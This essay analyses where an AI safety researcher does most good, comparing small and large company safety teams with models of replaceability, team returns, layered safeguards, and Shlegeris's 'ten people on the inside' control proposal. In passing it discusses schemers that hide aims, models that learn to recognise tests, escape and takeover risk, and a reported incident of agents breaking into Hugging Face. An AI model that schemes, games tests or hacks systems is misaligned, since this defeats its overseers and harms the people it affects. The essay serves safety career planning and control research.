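The arithmetic so far assumes that the company can tell who is best, but in practice it has to judge from interviews and test results. If those scores and true ability both follow normal distributions, the real gap between the top two scorers is the gap under perfect measurement multiplied by the correlation between score and ability. With 100 applicants and a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 0.36 to 0.18 standard deviations. 80,000 Hours added measurement error to its own model and also found that the gaps shrank. These errors also affect where the runner-up ends up. UCLA Anderson Review describes a model of recruitment in which the best-paying employers land the applicants they want but still overlook some excellent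 ones, and rejected applicants move on to the next company. An overlooked runner-up may be as good as the researcher. That lowers what she adds at the crowded company, but he also has more to offer wherever he goes next, which raises F.

### Who would take the job at the thinly staffed company?

If xAI or Meta didn't hire the researcher, it might hire nobody, in which case she adds the full 40 units. Or it might hire a capable engineer who doesn't worry about severe risks, like the one who contributes 10 units in the example. He could be as good as she is at stopping Grok from producing sexual images and still never check whether it deceives its users. He could even do harm by making problems harder to see, for instance by training a model until it passed a test without fixing what the test had found. If his contribution were −10, she would add 50.

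A third possibility is that the post exists only because she proposed it, in which case nobody loses a place and no other applicant would have done the work. *Replaceability: thinking on the margin* (2012) makes the related point that people who can choose what they work on, such as an academic who decides to study existential risk, make more difference than people who fill a role an employer has already defined. A reader of *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* thought the most valuable civil service job would be one they created for themselves, but expected that creating it would take long experience and knowledge of the institution. A newcomer to xAI would have neither, although she might find it easier to define her own role in a very small team.

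She can weight these possibilities by how likely they are. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the company hires nobody, a 40 per cent chance that it hires the engineer who produces 10 units, and a 10 per cent chance that it finds another worried researcher who produces 35. The alternative then produces 7.5 units on average, so she adds 32.5. Even if the company were certain to hire the engineer, she would add 30. Her own output matters much more than how hard she is to replace. If poor support cut it from 40 to 20 and the alternatives stayed the same, she would add only 12.5.

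There may also be a good reason why nobody else wants the job. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* lists undesirable jobs and jobs with high turnover among those where a person is hardest to replace. But it warns readers to be very careful about taking one, especially if they don't understand why others won't, because it can damage their health and make them less effective for the rest of their career. The paper recommends asking friends and family for advice, not just other effective altruists. The 40 units don't include any of this harm, since they cover only what she produces while she is there.

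### Would the company have paid for the work anyway?

These comparisons all concern people, but *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* looks at the company's budget. Safe products protect a company's reputation and help it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so it has a commercial reason to pay for some safety work. In a simple model, the company spends on safety until another dollar there earns no more than another dollar spent making its AI more capable. If the researcher's work is worth paying for by that standard, as training a model not to take harmful actions might be, the company would have paid someone else to do it. Her impact is then roughly zero, even if her particular post would have stayed empty.

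The essay also mentions a small downside. If the company would otherwise have had to pay more for somebody equally good, hiring the researcher saves it money, which it can spend on building more capable models faster. The essay gives this little weight because safety budgets are small. It adds that the saving would be a benefit at a company that mostly cares about the good of humanity and pursues it sensibly. Somebody who trusts Anthropic more than xAI would therefore count the saving in favour of joining Anthropic and against joining xAI.

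The objection weakens the case for the thinly staffed company more than the case for the crowded one. At the crowded company, the runner-up in the example would already produce 92 of her 100 units, which leaves at most 8 to subtract. But suppose that 25 of the 40 units she would produce at the thinly staffed company are safeguards the company would have bought anyway, from a new employee, a contractor or another team. The alternative to hiring her is then worth 25 units instead of 10, so she adds 15, and the crowded post is better once F exceeds 7.

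Companies don't adjust this smoothly, however. xAI pushed to expand its safety team after the wave of sexualised Grok images, so a researcher who had put the safeguards in place earlier would have prevented harm even if the company would eventually have paid for them. Commercial pressure is also weak where the damage would fall mainly on outsiders or come too late to affect sales. According to the essay, companies had little commercial reason to pay for work that bears on existential risk until the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking abilities, broke into that company, which hosts AI models. If so, more of what a safety researcher does will be work that companies would otherwise pay someone else to do.

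The essay also describes a second adjustment, which works like a thermostat. Alarming incidents make companies and governments more aware of the risks, so they put more effort into safety. Incidents then become rarer, and awareness and effort fall again. A researcher who prevents small incidents may therefore also prevent the reaction they would have caused. AI control measures are meant to stop a model from doing serious damage even if it is trying to. The essay even suggests that companies shouldn't install them until models would be able to take over without them. On this view, some of the implementation work that Buck Shlegeris wants people to do at careless companies could be slightly harmful if they do it too early.

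This conclusion rests on weak assumptions. It requires incidents serious enough to alarm people but not to do permanent damage, and a sensible reaction to them. According to the essay, the response may come late or overshoot, nobody may be sure whether a model is capable of taking over, and it is unclear how long control measures take to install. If they take many months, a company needs someone familiar with its systems before the danger arrives, and a company with two or three safety staff is the least likely to have such a person.

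The equilibrium objection leaves a newcomer mostly with work that isn't profitable. A company can sell a chatbot that refuses to write malware, but it gains much less from learning that a model behaves well only when it is being tested, particularly if the finding would delay a launch. *When is AI safety research harmful* similarly suggests that highly theoretical research is less likely to happen anyway than empirical research. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that even on commercially useful work, it matters that the people doing it care about the danger itself and not only about scoring well on visible safety measures. An engineer who wants a good score can stop when the model passes the test, but a researcher worried about deception would also check whether the model had merely learned to recognise the test.

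## Does each added researcher contribute less than the last?

A company that hires its first safety researcher will probably give her the most urgent job. By the time it hires its hundredth, others are already doing the urgent jobs, and the new researcher gets one that matters less. If safety teams grow like this, another researcher would add more at xAI than at Anthropic, even if nobody else wanted either job. But colleagues can make a researcher better at her work, and some work achieves nothing until enough people are doing it.

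### Xu's post and the replies

All of these possibilities came up in connection with Mark Xu's *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, which seems to date from late 2024. Xu compared Anthropic with Google DeepMind and suspected that Anthropic's pleasant culture drew too many people. He also thought DeepMind might well end up with the most capable models, because it had plenty of talent and owned its computers. Anthropic rented most of the computers it used, and a supplier such as Amazon might one day start a rival AI developer and stop renting them out. DeepMind had also just opened a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, so people who had picked Anthropic for its location could now join DeepMind without moving. But Xu accepted that politics and bureaucracy at DeepMind might make a researcher less productive.

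His reasoning follows a rule from another post, collected in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*. Comparing research on alignment with research on AI control, he wanted people to move between the two until one more unit of work in either would reduce the chance of catastrophe by the same amount. By the same rule, too many people work at Anthropic if the next person would do more good at DeepMind. The rule works as long as each extra person adds less than the one before. If each adds more, the larger team always looks like the better place for the next person, and it would be best to put everyone at one company.

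One reply suggested that each added researcher might contribute more than the last, because strong researchers in one place learn from each other and criticise each other's work.

Raymond Arnold, the commenter who hoped that Anthropic could become the one developer with a good enough safety culture, judged safety culture against a threshold. After spending at least tens of hours trying to understand and influence the culture at Anthropic and DeepMind, he thought Anthropic was still below the threshold but might reach it. He thought DeepMind had too many people and was too complex, and that too few of its people understood that a formal decision process can be a pretence while the company follows its incentives. On this view, a safety researcher does the most good at a company near the threshold. How near a company is depends on the share of its staff and leaders who care about safety, which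 may have little to do with the size of its safety team.

Neel Nanda and Scott Emmons, who both worked at DeepMind, encouraged readers to join them. Nanda added that every company developing advanced AI should have a good safety team. Emmons doubted Xu's warning that a job at an AI company could damage a researcher's later career. He noted that Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Beth Barnes had gone on to prominent posts in government or at nonprofits.

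The thread is now partly out of date. Anthropic has become one of the world's most valuable companies despite renting computers. One commenter's guess that DeepMind gives its safety researchers less to work with than Anthropic has gained a little support. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, from January 2026, compared the publications of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Safety's share of publications seemed to be rising slightly at DeepMind, but safety researchers there had told the author they found it harder to get resources. Their account is second-hand, and the estimates for the three companies were too uncertain to rank them with confidence.

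The evidence for Anthropic's reputation for a stronger safety culture has been mixed this year. In September 2026 one of its researchers resigned because he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). One resignation is weak evidence about a whole company, and Anthropic's decision in December to delay training supports the reputation. But Arnold had said a short pause would not persuade him. He wanted Anthropic to explain publicly why the problem is hard and to plan to argue, at least in some circumstances, for a worldwide shutdown of about twenty years or more.

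### Three curves

The table shows how much one more person would add to a team of 3 and to a team of 119 under each of three formulas for the value of a team of n people. Three is the top of the range reported for xAI's safety team in 2025, and 119 is Glass.ai's estimate for Anthropic. The two figures count different kinds of staff, so they are only illustrative. The units are arbitrary, so the numbers in the table can be compared only within a row.

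| Value of a team of n people | First person adds | Fourth person adds | 120th person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + n): falling returns | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.0083 |
| n^1.2: rising returns | 1 | 1.54 | 3.12 |
| n² ÷ (n² + 100): a threshold | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.0001 |

With the logarithm, the fourth person adds ln 5 − ln 4 = 0.223 and the 120th adds ln 121 − ln 120 = 0.0083, so the next hire adds about 27 times as much on the small team. The researcher would do more good on the small team unless her work there was less than about 4 per cent as effective as at the large company. In the invented example from the first section, her lower output and the smaller chance that xAI would use it made her work there one-fifth as effective. On this curve, she would still add about five times as much at xAI as at the large company.

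There is some reason to think returns are logarithmic. In a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas that contain many different problems. People tend to solve the easiest and most valuable problems first, so each doubling of resources brings roughly the same amount of progress. Progress should therefore be steady when resources grow exponentially. In one of his examples, the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly linearly while spending on them grew exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had earlier found the same pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries.

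Cotton-Barratt claims only that the law is a good approximation over a reasonable range, and he expects it to fail at the beginning and end of a field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted the first-rate contributors to various fields and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in new fields. Safety work on advanced AI is probably closer to a new field. Under a square-root law, the fourth person adds 0.268 and the 120th adds 0.046. The small team's advantage then falls from 27 times to about 6 times, and it disappears if her work there is less than about 17 per cent as effective as it would be on the large team.

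Which people n counts also matters. If she puts safeguards into one company's systems, n is the number of people already doing that there. If she publishes research that any developer can use, she shares a pool of unsolved problems with the whole field, so n is the number of technical safety researchers everywhere, about 600 in 2025. She would be roughly the 601st wherever she worked, so the 27-fold advantage disappears, and she should choose the employer that would help her produce and publish the most.

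The second curve describes a team whose members make one another more productive. If value grows as team size to the power 1.2, the next person adds about twice as much to the team of 119 as to the team of 3. But this requires the benefits of having more colleagues to continue as the team grows, so that the average member of the large team achieves about twice as much as the average member of the small one. The company must also never run out of valuable work for them.

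The third curve represents the worry that a lone researcher is wasted. The first person adds only 0.010. The sixth adds 0.065, more than anyone before or after, and with ten people the team reaches half the value it could ever have. Six people who joined an empty company together would add 0.044 each, more than four times what the first would add alone, which is a reason for researchers to coordinate their moves. (Whether so few can act at all depends on the company's leaders as well as on arithmetic.)

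This curve doesn't support the common argument that a threshold favors the large team. The 120th person adds about 0.0001, far less than even the first person at an empty company, because a team of 119 is already well past the threshold. Anthropic would have the advantage only if the threshold were much higher. If a team needed about 54 people to reach half its potential, the fourth and the 120th person would add about the same. If it needed 200, the 120th would add about 19 times as much as the fourth. Arguing for Anthropic on these grounds therefore means believing that even a team of more than a hundred still has too few people.

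### Evidence from university research groups

To see how much colleagues help, one can compare research groups of different sizes. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, used the grades that British university groups received in the national Research Assessment Exercise of 2008. They calculated each group's quality from the proportions of its work in the top three grades, with the same weights that the English funding formula used:

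quality = world-leading share + 3/7 × internationally excellent share + 1/7 × internationally recognised share

In this model, a group's total strength is its quality per head multiplied by the number of people. Strength comes partly from individuals and partly from pairs of colleagues who work together. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so each member has more possible partners as the group grows, and quality per head rises with size. But nobody can work closely with an unlimited number of people, so beyond some breakpoint the group splits into smaller ones, and further growth raises quality much less.

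The data for applied mathematics fitted this pattern. The 45 groups ranged from one person to about 80, and the breakpoint was 12.5 people, give or take 1.8. Below the breakpoint, a new member contributes her own work and also improves the work of everyone already there, so she adds more as the group grows. Kenna and Berche found that she adds less to a group of fewer than about 6.2 people than she would to a large group, but more to a group of between 6.2 and 12.5. They called the lower threshold the critical mass. In physics, where most of the groups' members did experiments, the critical mass was 12.7, which puts the breakpoint at about 25. *Statistics of statisticians* (2011) applied the same method to British groups in statistics and operational research, and also concluded that a discipline gains most from support for groups between the critical mass and the breakpoint.

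A safety team of 3 would be below the critical mass in either subject, and a team of 119 would be far above the breakpoint, so these results favour the large team. To estimate by how much, suppose that quality starts from zero, rises in proportion to group size until the breakpoint, and then stays flat. The total strength of a small group is then proportional to the square of its size, so the fourth member adds 16 − 9 = 7 units. In a large group, each new member adds as many units as the breakpoint, which is 12.5 in applied mathematics and about 25 in physics. The fourth member of the small team therefore adds 56 per cent as much as a new member of the large team in applied mathematics, and 28 per cent as much in physics. The difference is smaller if a lone researcher can already do decent work. It would be larger if quality kept rising slowly beyond the breakpoint, but *Normalization of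 peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines* (2010) reports no significant rise in disciplines where the breakpoint is fairly high.

Colleagues therefore seem to help a lot, but most of the benefit comes from the first dozen or two. This is evidence against the curve n^1.2, in which quality rises at every size. It also suggests that if Meta built a safety team of 20, a researcher there could get much of the benefit she would get from colleagues at Anthropic.

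These figures don't contradict the logarithm. The assessors graded the quality of the research, whereas returns fall in Cotton-Barratt's account because the world has less need for another paper on the same problem. A newcomer to a large team can be more productive than she would be elsewhere and still work on less valuable problems. If her productivity on the small team were 28 to 56 per cent of what it would be on the large one, and the value of the remaining work followed the logarithm, the small team's advantage would shrink from 27-fold to between 7-fold and 15-fold.

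The British results may not show that colleagues improve one another, because good groups attract money and applicants, so quality could be the cause of size. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but don't think it is the main explanation. *Academic research groups* (2015), which revisits the theory, argues that if size were only a result of quality, the best groups would keep pulling further ahead as they grew, with no breakpoint. The argument is reasonable, but grades from a single year can't settle the matter. A stronger test would follow researchers before and after they lost a colleague for reasons unrelated to their work, such as a sudden death. The evidence for a gradual benefit from colleagues is better than the evidence for a threshold. *Academic research groups* notes that several analyses of citation counts found no evidence of a critical mass in the traditional sense, a size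 at which poor research suddenly becomes acceptable.

The results may also not apply well to AI companies. Kenna and Berche left out engineering because they could see no clear pattern there, and safety work inside a company has at least as much in common with engineering as with applied mathematics. They also could not account for collaboration between universities and industry. Large university groups can divide up teaching and administration, which helps their research but would matter less at a company where nobody teaches. The exercise graded research, so it has little bearing on how many people it takes to install a safeguard or stop a release.

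### O-rings and Swiss cheese

Counting heads treats every researcher as doing the same kind of work. In practice, the value of one person's work often depends on how well other people do theirs. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, turned the O-ring process into a formula for what a firm produces:

expected output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

Here k is the firm's capital, α measures how much capital matters, n is the number of tasks, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Each q is the average share of the product's full value that remains after one worker's task. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95 per cent of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless. The firm cannot make up for one bad worker by hiring two mediocre ones.

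Because the q's multiply, a skilled worker is worth more among skilled colleagues. Suppose that keeping a model safe takes ten tasks, and the researcher would raise the q of one of them from 0.6 to 0.95. If the other nine are also at 0.95, the chance that everything works rises by 22 percentage points. If the other nine are at 0.6, it rises by about a third of a point, so the same improvement is worth over 60 times as much at the more careful company. Kremer concludes that firms with good staff will pay the most for another good worker, so the best people end up together. If safety works this way, a concentration of strong researchers at Anthropic would be sensible, rather than the result of too many people choosing a pleasant place to work. The commenter who brought O-rings into the discussion of Xu's post concluded, though, that anyone who believes this model might be less keen to work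 at any AI company.

Kremer also considers work done in stages, where people can spot a mistake and stop before wasting more effort. The most skilled workers then belong at the later stages, where a mistake destroys more finished work. For a safety team, this suggests putting the strongest people on the last checks before a release.

Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, contrasts fragile O-ring jobs with foolproof ones, which have diminishing returns and in which two mediocre workers are as good as one excellent one. AI companies probably have both kinds. Extra readers of ordinary ability could have shared the reading in Anthropic's review of 141,000 test runs. Working out whether a clever model could fool a monitor is more like an O-ring job, since several people who each miss the flaw are no better than one.

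In the Swiss-cheese model, the chances of failure multiply instead, because a danger has to get through every layer to do harm. If every layer misses half of all dangers, a company with one layer lets through 50 per cent, and a second layer cuts this by 25 percentage points. A company with five layers lets through only about 3 per cent, and a sixth cuts this by about 1.6 points. The next layer therefore helps the company with one layer 16 times as much as the company with five, and a first layer at a company with none would help even more.

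This assumes that each layer of protection has different weaknesses. Two tests that both fail when a model detects that it is being tested offer little more protection than one. A researcher who brings a new method to a large team can therefore add more than you would expect from the number of existing layers, while one who builds another version of an existing test adds less.

Real safeguards combine the two models. A system that monitors AI agents for sabotage needs working software, someone to read its alerts, and someone with the authority to stop an agent. These steps follow the O-ring model because the system is useless if one is missing. Even excellent software stops no sabotage if nobody acts on its alerts. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, the system stops about 73 per cent of sabotage. The complete system then serves as one layer among the company's other safeguards, as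 in the Swiss cheese model.

At Anthropic, the researcher would probably improve one step in a layer whose other steps already work, and other layers would catch some of what that layer missed. At xAI, she might have to supply every step of a layer herself. Completing the layer would add a great deal because so few others would back it up, but completing only two steps out of three would achieve almost nothing.

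### An accident anywhere

The calculations so far have treated the two companies as equally dangerous, but one may be much riskier than the other. If a severe accident at either company would harm everyone, the researcher should care about the chance that it happens anywhere. Suppose that this chance is 2 per cent at one company and 10 per cent at the other over some period, and that the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one accident is then:

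1 − (0.98 × 0.90) = 11.8 per cent

Now suppose she could remove a hundredth of the risk at whichever company she joins. At the safer company, the risk would fall from 2 per cent to 1.98, and the overall chance of an accident would fall by 0.018 percentage points. At the riskier one, the risk would fall from 10 per cent to 9.9, and the overall chance would fall by 0.098 points, about five times as much. She should still choose the safer company if the share of risk she could remove at the riskier one is less than about 18 per cent of the share she could remove at the safer one.

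The O-ring calculation also applies to whole companies. Within a company, multiplication is a reason to join colleagues who already do their work well, but between companies it is a reason to fix the riskier developer, because the safer one's good work protects nobody if the accident happens elsewhere. Even if Anthropic were the 2 per cent company and removed all of its own risk, the world would still face the other company's 10 per cent. This is a problem for Arnold's hope of having at least one good developer, which he admitted he found hard to justify. One good developer protects people from the others only if it changes what they do, for example by sharing methods that they adopt.

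The figures of 2 and 10 per cent are invented. Real figures would depend on how capable a company's models are as well as how careless the company is. A company with poor safeguards may pose little catastrophic risk if its models are too weak to do much damage, while a careful company at the frontier may pose more. This is why Xu cared about who would build the smartest models. His argument for DeepMind gets weaker if someone else builds them, and the argument for xAI or Meta depends on their models being capable enough to be dangerous.

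Simply multiplying the fivefold advantage by the 27-fold one from the logarithm would be a mistake, because the reason a company is risky also affects how much one person can do there. If a company carries a risk of 10 per cent because nobody has yet added the obvious safeguards, one researcher might remove far more than a hundredth of that risk. But if the risk is that high because the company's leaders release models whatever their staff find, she might remove almost none of it.

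## Can one person, or a handful, achieve anything without backing?

Leaders who ignore their safety staff may still leave them free to do some useful things. In his January 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control at the nonprofit Redwood Research, tried to work out what those things might be. Some staff at Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that he was too optimistic about what a few people can get done in a large company.

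### Ten people in a careless company

Shlegeris describes AI developers at four levels of caution. The most careful wants less than a 1 per cent chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, and less than 5 per cent even if they try hard to get past its safeguards. The second is reasonable but too rushed to install safeguards properly. The third is also rushed, bad at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. The fourth is fighting a war for survival and considers an AI takeover no worse than losing to its enemy.

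His ten people work for the third. Their company pays occasional lip service to the dangers of very advanced AI, but it doesn't take misalignment seriously. It worries least about schemers, models that hide unintended aims until they can act on them. The ten do worry about schemers, but they have little political capital. But like many start-ups, the company lets people do a job if they are willing to, so the ten can install safeguards as long as letting them carry on is less trouble for the company than firing them.

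The safeguards have to use little computing power, because the ten have only a small share of the company's. They also have to require almost nothing from anyone else, because the company will remove a safeguard that makes other people's jobs harder. The ten can still build something complicated if they handle all the complexity themselves, and Shlegeris says this has made him keener on control techniques that a single team can run.

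Some invented figures show why the second limit matters. If a safeguard takes ten minutes a week from each of 1,000 researchers, that adds up to 167 hours a week, about what four people work full time. That is a lot for a group of ten to take from colleagues who never asked for the safeguard. A system that checks records the company already keeps might take the ten much longer to build, but it would take none of their colleagues' time.

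The ten could also collect evidence of danger, to make the company more willing to act, or do alignment research to produce a model they would be as comfortable as possible trusting with decisions. Shlegeris concentrates on safeguards because he works on them. He expects many more worried people to work outside the company than inside it, so he wants outsiders to develop techniques now that need few resources and that the ten can install later. This partly answers the worry about critical mass, because a group too small to do good research might still be able to install techniques that others developed.

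One reader suggested safeguards that also improve the product, such as ones that catch jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into breaking its rules). A careless company would have a reason to keep these, but it might also have built them without the ten. The ten would add most by working on safeguards that the company would allow but would never ask for.

### What insiders said against it

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, doubted there were many such openings. His biggest objection was that almost anything useful disturbs someone else's work. He thought Shlegeris vastly underestimated how complex a large company's systems are and how many constraints they have to satisfy. Another commenter agreed, saying that people in a hurry treat something that barely works as finished and move on, and that anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk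 of breaking it.

Shlegeris replied that Shah was relying too much on his experience of Google, which has more complicated systems than most companies. He was also thinking mainly of the AI systems a company uses internally, which are easier to change than products with millions of users. Shah accepted that the ten could probably monitor internal use after the fact. That would disrupt some people's work only slightly, and the ten could combine it with analysis the company wanted for its own reasons.

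So the two agree on at least one useful safeguard. But checking an AI agent's actions afterwards helps only if the company can still undo the harm or stop the agent from doing worse. Blocking an action until it has been checked would protect against more, but somebody would have to wait for the check, and the ten would again be making other people's jobs harder.

Another reader listed reasons why even measures that require little from the company might fail. The company might keep its teams apart, so the ten would have to ask someone on each risky project to do the checks for them. It might decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them. Or its leaders might use AI to do most of the work and run the most advanced project with a small trusted group that excludes the ten.

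Shah thought information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people, even if nobody intends it. He admitted he might be generalising from Google, but he was willing to bet that more employees of Anthropic and OpenAI would agree than disagree. The safety teams at X that couldn't work out whom to contact at xAI had the same problem.

These difficulties multiply when a safeguard needs help from several teams. If each team has an 80 per cent chance of helping in time, a safeguard that needs five teams has a 33 per cent chance of working, and one that needs ten has an 11 per cent chance. This supports Shlegeris's preference for safeguards that one team can run, but it also supports Shah's view that few useful safeguards can be run by one team.

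Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, thought Shlegeris far overestimated the influence and resources that worried employees would have at such a company. Shah agreed. He thought ten very well-chosen people might do something, but ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much. Shlegeris accepted that some of the ten would need drive and political skill that are unusual, though not unheard of, among people in AI safety.

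That concession matters a lot to anyone thinking of going alone. If one safety researcher in ten has these skills, a random group of ten has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one person who does. The chance is 27 per cent for a group of three, reportedly the maximum size of xAI's safety team for most of 2025, and 10 per cent for a lone researcher. A researcher with two job offers isn't a random draw, though, and may have a good idea of whether she has the skills.

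An irresponsible company might also block publication, as one of Shlegeris's commenters warned. A ban would do little harm to a safeguard that works only inside the company, but it would ruin most research that other companies could use. In the earlier example, the researcher's own company had a 30 per cent chance of using her method, and two other companies adopted it. If she couldn't publish, only the 30 per cent chance at her own company would remain, and her work would lose 87 per cent of its value.

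### How much computing power would they get?

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3 per cent of the company's computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped him develop the essay's ideas, persuaded him to go that high. A company of this kind might have about 1,000 researchers, so equal shares would give ten of them 1 per cent. Greenblatt thought they could get more because some of what they wanted, such as monitoring the company's own use of AI or training a model to give forecasts and advice, would be easy to justify on several grounds.

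Shah also started from 1 per cent but lowered his estimate to 0.3 per cent. The ten wouldn't be making models more capable, which takes a lot of computing power. Their work would presumably also be worth less to the company than what its other researchers were doing, or the others would already be doing it. He thought even a well-chosen ten would get something more like 1 per cent.

For a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, the estimates work out as follows.

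| Estimate | Share for the ten | Per year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | 3% | $300 million | $30 million |
| Equal share | 1% | $100 million | $10 million |
| Shah | 0.3% | $30 million | $3 million |

By Shlegeris's figure, each of the ten has three times as much as the average researcher, which would be surprising at a company that doesn't care about their work. Shah doesn't think much depends on this, because he believes 0.3 per cent is enough for some useful safety work.

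How much computing power the ten need depends on the task. Suppose AI agents use half of the company's computing power, and checking an agent's work takes 2 per cent of the power needed to do it. Checking everything would then take 1 per cent of the company's total. With 3 per cent, the ten could check it all and have plenty left for research. With 0.3 per cent, they could check less than a third and would have to pick the records that looked most dangerous. That is far better than checking nothing, especially if a few kinds of work carry most of the risk. The smaller share would hamper alignment research much more if it involved training large models.

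A commenter who also found 3 per cent too high compared it with OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team, set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much cleverer than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, though people usually remember the promise as a fifth of all its computing power. The commenter thought 3 per cent of everything was probably more than OpenAI had promised.

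Whether three per cent was enough to meet the promise depends on how fast OpenAI's computing power grew and what the promise meant. Suppose computing power doubled every year, so that the company used 1, 2, 4 and 8 units over the four years, or 15 in total. If the team had a fifth of the first year's machines throughout, it would use 0.8 units, or 5.3 per cent of the total. If it got a fifth of the first year's use, spread over the four years, its share would be only 1.3 per cent. If computing power tripled every year, the shares would be 2 and 0.5 per cent. Three per cent is therefore more than the promised share in three of the four cases.

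The team doesn't seem to have received even that. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that its computing budget never came close to the promised fifth and that leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI later said it had promised the computing power to safety work, not to this team in particular. But Dan H, a commenter on the EA Forum, had heard OpenAI employees complain that Superalignment had too much computing power and they had too little. Both accounts could be true, because a small team can have more computing power per person than its colleagues and still get much less than it was promised.

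In September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI reportedly shifted 5 to 10 per cent of its computing power to safety. That would be many times Shah's estimate for the ten, but OpenAI's safety staff is much larger, and the shift comes to between 0.025 and 0.05 per cent for each of the roughly 200 people Zico Kolter described. Each of the ten would get 0.03 per cent by Shah's estimate and 0.3 per cent by Shlegeris's. The comparison is crude, because many of the 200 need little computing power and may have had some before the shift. Still, if staff at a company that has just had a serious accident get about as much as Shah expects, ten people at an indifferent company seem unlikely to get ten times as much.

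### What can one person do alone?

People disagree about the ten partly because they disagree about which tasks the ten would attempt. The table sorts common safety tasks by whose help they need.

| Help needed | Tasks | Most likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| None | Testing a model she already has access to; adapting a published method; advising colleagues; keeping a written record of concerns | She lacks access or time |
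| Colleagues | Building a monitoring system and keeping it running; reading its alerts; reviewing large numbers of test runs | A skill is missing, or another team won't change its code |
| A decision from the top | Delaying a release; stopping a training run; getting a large share of computing power; publishing embarrassing results; setting rules for other teams | Leaders refuse |

The same task can need one person, several people, or the backing of the company's leaders, depending on its scope. One person with access can check last month's records for signs of sabotage. Checking every day, with somebody ready to respond at night, takes several people. Giving them the authority to shut down an important project requires a decision by the company's leaders. At a careless company, a lone researcher could check last month's records, and ten people might manage the daily checks and night response.

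Tasks in the bottom row can matter so much that even a small chance of success is worth a lot. Suppose a year of tasks she can do alone is worth 2 units, and delaying a dangerous release is worth 100. If she has a 1 per cent chance of causing the delay, that adds 1 unit, half as much as her work alone. At a company where her chance is 5 per cent, it adds 5 units, and most of her value comes from influencing the leaders. This favours a company with some backing for safety, even if it already has many safety staff, provided its leaders wouldn't have made the same decision without her.

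A researcher's best way to influence leaders may be to show them evidence. In *Ryan Greenblatt's shortform*, Greenblatt doubts that ordinary employees can do much to change high-stakes decisions by pressuring a company's leaders, but he thinks empirical evidence could change the views of Anthropic's leaders. OpenAI's decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns suggests that this can happen at other companies. One person can sometimes produce such evidence, for example with a test that shows a model deceiving its users, but it will only make a difference if a leader looks at the result and is prepared to lose money because of it.

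### How large does a minority have to be?

Shlegeris's ten people only want the company to tolerate them. Changing how everyone else behaves is harder, and some research has examined how many people it takes.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members played in pairs. Both saw the same face and suggested a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who all used the same new name in every round. When confederates made up about 25 per cent of a group or more, the rest of the group switched to the new name, but smaller minorities failed to bring about the switch.

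If a company of 1,000 researchers worked like this, 250 of them would have to insist on a safer way of working, and the ten would be far too few. But few decisions involve everyone. A quarter of Meta's core group of 100 to 200 people would be 25 to 50, compared with the five safety researchers in the 2025 tally. A quarter of a 12-person team that prepares a model for release would be three. On these figures, a small group would do better to join one important team together than to spread out across the company.

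The experiment was very different from an AI company, though. Participants didn't care which name won as long as theirs matched their partner's, whereas people who build AI models may lose a bonus or a lead over a competitor if they slow down. The experiment also had no managers, who in a company could impose a new rule on everybody or dismiss the minority. The confederates never wavered, which would be hard for employees who have to get on with their colleagues for years. Even in the researchers' own model, the tipping point rises when people remember more of their past encounters. The 25 per cent figure is best taken as evidence that a small increase in numbers can sometimes matter a great deal, not as a target for a safety team.

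Older experiments suggest that a first ally helps people most in keeping to their own judgement. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes studies in which students had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after everyone else in the room had deliberately given the same wrong answer. The students went along with the majority on about 37 per cent of these trials, but only about a quarter as often when one other person in the room gave the right answer. A researcher who joins the two or three safety staff at xAI should therefore find it much easier to keep saying that a model is dangerous than if she were the only one.

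Holding on to an opinion is easier than spreading it. Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969), in *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority in a Color Perception Task*, put two confederates in groups of six and had them call blue slides green. When the two always said green, the other four agreed with them in about 8 per cent of their answers. When the two were inconsistent, this fell to about 1 per cent. Even a consistent third of the group changed few answers, but its claim was absurd, and a safety researcher with good evidence ought to do better.

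In *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life*, Kanter (1977) studied the few women in the sales force of a large American industrial firm. She argued that people who make up less than about 15 per cent of a group become tokens, whom colleagues watch closely and treat as representatives of their kind. The comparison with safety researchers is imperfect, because they choose their cause and can keep quiet about it. But the only person at a company who warns about misalignment may well find that one false alarm counts against every later warning, whereas on a team of a hundred the same mistake would reflect only on the person who made it.

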